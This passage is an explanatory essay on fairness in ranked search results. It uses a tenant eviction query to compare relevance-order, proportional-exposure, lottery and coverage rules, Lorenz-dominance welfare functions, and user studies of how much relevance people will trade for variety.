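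A minimum standard is easier to explain. The designer decides how much relevance each page must keep, then serves as many people as possible within that limit. A minimum of 95% produces the page A, B, D, and a minimum of 90% produces A, D, E. But small changes in the minimum can matter a lot. At 98%, the page stays as it was, because A, B, D keeps only 97.8% of the relevance. Relevance above the minimum also has no value under this rule, so a designer following it would give up 8% of the relevance to serve one more tenant in a thousand. A weighted sum would prevent that trade, so it makes sense to choose the page with a weighted sum and use a minimum to limit the damage if the weight is wrong.

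The distance r sets a minimum standard for individual documents rather than whole pages. *Representation Online Matters* advises designers to check their models before using such cut-offs, because a model may score some groups' content too low.

Both methods can choose only from the documents that the first pass retrieves. Pinterest's engineers describe a simple remedy that widens the search until the candidates include a minimum number from each group, or until it reaches a fixed limit that keeps it from becoming too slow. For the eviction query, that means fetching five candidates instead of three. Another version takes less computation. It keeps the best documents from each group among those whose distance the system has already calculated and would otherwise discard, so the search isn't widened.

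### Welfare functions and Lorenz dominance

A total or an average doesn't show who loses from a change. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, by Do and colleagues, applies a test from welfare economics to the whole distribution. The test orders searchers from worst off to best off and keeps a running total of their benefits, then does the same for publishers' exposure. One set of running totals Lorenz-dominates another if none of its totals is lower and at least one is higher. A ranking counts as fair unless another possible ranking Lorenz-dominates it for one group without lowering any running total for the other.

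An invented case with three searchers and three publishers shows how this works.

| Ranking | Searchers' benefits | Running totals | Publishers' exposure | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 1, 5, 9 | 1, 6, 15 | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 6 |
| Redistributed | 3, 5, 7 | 3, 8, 15 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 6 |
| Levelled down | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 6 |
| Equal exposure | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 7, 12 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 4, 6 |

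The redistributed ranking is better than the uneven one for both searchers and publishers. It is also better than the levelled-down ranking, which makes searchers perfectly equal but doesn't help the worst off. An ordinary Lorenz curve wouldn't show this because it plots shares, whereas the running totals used here fall when people lose something. The test is therefore not open to the levelling-down objection. It can't be used to rank the redistributed ranking against the one with equal exposure, because redistribution is better for searchers and equal exposure is better for publishers.

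To make that choice, the designer maximises a welfare function:

welfare = (1 − λ) × sum over searchers of f(benefit) + λ × sum over publishers of f(exposure)

The weight λ sets how much each side counts. The function f flattens as benefits grow, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. A function that flattens more sharply gives more weight to the worst off. If f is the square root, raising a benefit from 1 to 2 adds 0.41, while raising one from 7 to 8 adds only 0.18. With this f, the redistributed ranking scores higher unless λ is above about 0.87. Do and colleagues prove that every f of this kind produces a ranking that passes their test, provided both sides have some weight.

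The system starts with an ordinary ranking for each searcher. It then rescores the documents, adding a bonus for publishers who have had little exposure and giving relevance more weight for searchers who are getting poor results. It sorts by the new scores, combines the new rankings with the earlier ones, and repeats. Each round needs only one sort per searcher.

In a test on the listening records of 1,900 Last.fm users, the method gave users more total benefit than three rival methods whenever the Gini coefficient of exposure was 0.5 or less. When the researchers measured inequality by standard deviation, a rival that aimed for equal exposure did best. In a second test, which recommended Twitter users to each other, giving strong priority to the worst off raised the total benefit of the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280 but lowered the total for all 13,000 users from about 17,000 to 6,400.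 Few people would accept that trade-off for friend recommendations, though some might for legal advice.

The method assumes that the system knows how much each person benefits and that these amounts are comparable between people. As Do and colleagues admit, real systems can measure only proxies such as clicks. These can be misleading, as with the tenants who click on a guide they can't follow.

Later work offers other ways to favour the worst off. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) weights people by their position from worst off to best off, an approach that can generate every ranking that passes the Lorenz test. Maximising the product of impacts, as Saito and Joachims do, is equivalent to using a logarithm for f on the publishers' side alone.

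Takehi, Diaz and Sakai (2025), in *Diversification as Risk Minimization*, protect searchers who enter the same query but want different things. They show that averaging over needs can fail badly. If 51% of searchers want one thing and 49% another, a standard diversity score prefers a page that ignores the 49%, because a result for the larger group scores higher in every place. But considering only the worst-served need can give rare needs too much weight, since a need shared by one searcher in a million could take up a place.

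Takehi and colleagues measure the average loss among the worst-served fraction of searchers, and the designer chooses the fraction. Suppose it is 25%, and a tenant without an answer has a loss of 1. The page A, B, C scores 1 because no one in the worst-served quarter gets an answer. A, B, D scores 0.6 because it fails 15% of all tenants, who make up 60% of that quarter. A, D, E scores 0. The algorithm builds the page one document at a time, adding the one that lowers this score most and using average relevance to break ties. Here it picks A, D, E. On two search collections and a set of film ratings, it reduced worst-case failures by up to 33% while average relevance fell by as little as 2%. The designer has to know or estimate how common each need is, a problem they leave to others.

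### Ways to deliver the choice

A lottery needs no record of earlier searches, but it can be uneven when a query is rare. A guide with a 20% chance of first place has a 33% chance of never getting it in five searches. Rotation would give each of the five guides exactly one turn. The system must keep count, though, and a publisher could send fake queries to use up its rivals' turns.

Reserved places guarantee a result on every page. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes how LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters uses this approach. For each search, the system calculates the shares of men and women among all candidates who meet the recruiter's criteria and reorders the top results to match, so the target changes with the query. Places reserved for types of tenant would work similarly, except that the target would come from the people searching instead of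 the documents found.

Labels can make a distant result useful to people who didn't know they needed it. If D appears under the heading "If you live in public housing", tenants there learn that different rules apply to them. Everyone else can skip D without opening it, so the loss of relevance is smaller in practice.

The system could ask tenants which kind of help they need. If a phone shows only one result and every tenant answers, the share served rises from 60% to 100%. If half of them ignore the question and see A, it is still 80%. Asking works best when people know the answer and don't mind giving it. Some tenants won't know whether their building counts as public housing, and an undocumented immigrant may not want to tell a search company anything about her home.

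### How much relevance people will give up

Han, Shah and Saelid (2021) report the most direct test in *Users' Perception of Search Engine Biases and Satisfaction*. They showed people two pages of results side by side for the same query, one from Bing and one with three of the ten results replaced by lower-ranked ones to balance two subtopics. The analysis covered 2,134 choices by 111 people. When the changes were among the first five results, people preferred Bing's page 56.6% of the time. When the changes were among the last five, the choices split evenly.

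About 30% of the reasons participants chose from the survey's list were that they saw no difference between the pages or didn't care about it. But the stated reasons aren't very reliable, since "more results on the same topic" was the most common one even among people who had chosen the more varied page. The participants were also judging queries that weren't their own, and a tenant in public housing might well prefer a page that a stranger finds less consistent.

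Han and colleagues' result suggests that adding variety does the least harm in the lower half of the page. Unfortunately, publishers also gain least from being shown there.

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* reports a trial in which attendees at a 2020 computer science conference, who had their own information needs, used a system that recommended papers. The system ranked papers by estimated relevance for 213 attendees. For the other 248, it drew each paper's score at random from the range of plausible values. The random draws roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure and reduced the Gini coefficient from 0.330 to 0.300.

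People in both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations. Those with the random draws read fewer abstracts on average (2.7 compared with 3.7) and saved more bookmarks (0.61 compared with 0.32), but none of the differences was statistically significant. The groups were too small for the trial to rule out a real loss, but it is better evidence that nobody gave up on the system.

LinkedIn ran a much larger test in 2018, showing the reordered results to half of several hundred thousand recruiters for three weeks. The share of searches whose results were representative of the qualified candidates rose from 33% to 95%. The number of messages that recruiters sent and the number that candidates accepted each changed by no more than about 1%, which was not significant. LinkedIn then gave the new ranking to all its recruiters. This is strong evidence that the change did recruiters little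 harm, but they probably look through many candidates per search and may find several equally suitable, while a tenant who reads only three results has less room for substitutes.

When people can choose, they may lean slightly towards the familiar. Slokom and Bellogin (2026), in *Beyond Centralization*, let 22 people switch between personalised film recommendations and a more varied list over 53 days. Participants clicked on 65.4% of the personalised recommendations and 62.1% of the varied ones. With only 1,867 recommendations in total, this gap could easily be due to chance. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that variety works best as an option for users. That seems right for films, but tenants who don't know that they need D have no reason to switch the option on, and publishers would depend on searchers choosing something that has little obvious benefit for them.

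Variety may also burden some users more than others. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) found that people with short or unstable histories on a recommendation system reached their limit for unfamiliar material sooner than people with long ones. A rule that promotes obscure publishers equally to everyone could therefore serve newcomers worst, and ordinary fairness measures wouldn't detect this.

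### The rules side by side

The rules from earlier sections give these results for the eviction query when tenants read three results.

| Rule | Relevance lost | Tenants served | Publishers shown over time | Smallest share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance order (A, B, C) | 0% | 60% | 3 of 5 | 0% |
| Proportional exposure | 7% | 75–89% | 5 of 5 | 17.5% |
| Equal lottery | 8% | 84% | 5 of 5 | 20% |
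| Coverage list (A, D, E) | 8% | 100% | 3 of 5 | 0% |
| A, B or C in turn, then D and E | 10% | 100% | 5 of 5 | 15.6% |

If a benefit means a useful answer, the rule in the last row Lorenz-dominates both the relevance order and the coverage list, because it serves at least as many tenants as either and spreads exposure more evenly. It does not dominate the lottery, which is even better for publishers. But if a benefit means relevance weighted by attention, the relevance order dominates the coverage list, because it scores higher and the two spread exposure equally unevenly. What counts as a benefit therefore matters more here than which formula is used.

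The loss of relevance also depends on the attention curve. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* found that different curves can lead to very different conclusions about whether a ranking is biased. If tenants pay equal attention to all three results, the coverage list loses 10% and the lottery 7%. If attention falls with the square of the rank, the coverage list loses 4% and the lottery 10%. A designer comparing the two needs real data on how far people read.

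Each row is based on a different moral premise. Besides reward and fitness, Ekstrand and colleagues take exogenous rights and compensation from Moulin. Exogenous rights are claims that people bring with them, such as equal votes. Compensation gives extra consideration to people who face higher costs.

Relevance order suits someone who thinks fairness means judging every document by one standard and accepting the result. It resembles the principle of fitness, which puts resources where they do the most good, but of the five rules it serves the fewest tenants. Proportional exposure is based on the principle of reward. Singh and Joachims consider it reasonable even if searchers lose something, a view that is hard to accept unless publishers have earned their exposure. The lottery treats exposure as a right that every publisher of a good enough guide holds equally.

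Fitness supports the coverage list, and so does compensation, because the tenants who need plain language have the fewest alternatives. The last rule puts searchers' needs first, then divides what is left among publishers whose guides are interchangeable. Someone who thinks searchers and publishers both have claims, but that losing a home is worse than losing readers, should probably choose this rule. It lowers relevance by about 2 more percentage points because it shows B or C in A's place, and the tenants may never notice the difference.

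### Who should set the weights

Do and colleagues leave the parameters of their welfare function to whoever runs the system. LinkedIn chose its target, guided by its own goals and its customers' interest in diverse candidates. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* says this took agreement among the product, legal, public relations and engineering teams, and it leaves open how to choose such targets in general. It doesn't list job seekers among those who had to agree, although the target determines how often recruiters see them.

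Searchers may not separate relevance from fairness the way designers do. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) describes workshops where people discussed what they wanted from ranked results. They mentioned relevance most often, but took it to include trustworthiness, good evidence and suitability to the context. They also expected results to be free of bias and commercial influence, and some wanted a way to report bad results. Designers who use a formula that trades "relevance" off against "fairness" may therefore be counting as a sacrifice something that searchers consider part of a good answer.

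It seems sensible to divide the decision according to what each group knows. Housing advisers and tenants are the best judges of which needs lie behind an eviction query. Tests with searchers can show how much relevance a results page can lose before people find it less useful. The operator can then set a minimum level of relevance and publish it in terms that outsiders can dispute, such as "we give up at most 10% of relevance to serve more kinds of tenant". Publishers should have a say in how the system chooses among interchangeable guides, since searchers have little at stake in that choice.

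The operator should also tell searchers, both because of Elgesem's point about trust and because, if the system draws its results at random, a second search helps only the tenants who know to try one. The operator needn't publish the exact value of r, since doing so could help spammers place pages just inside it. A line above the results saying that they cover several situations, with a link to the rest, would be enough for most people.
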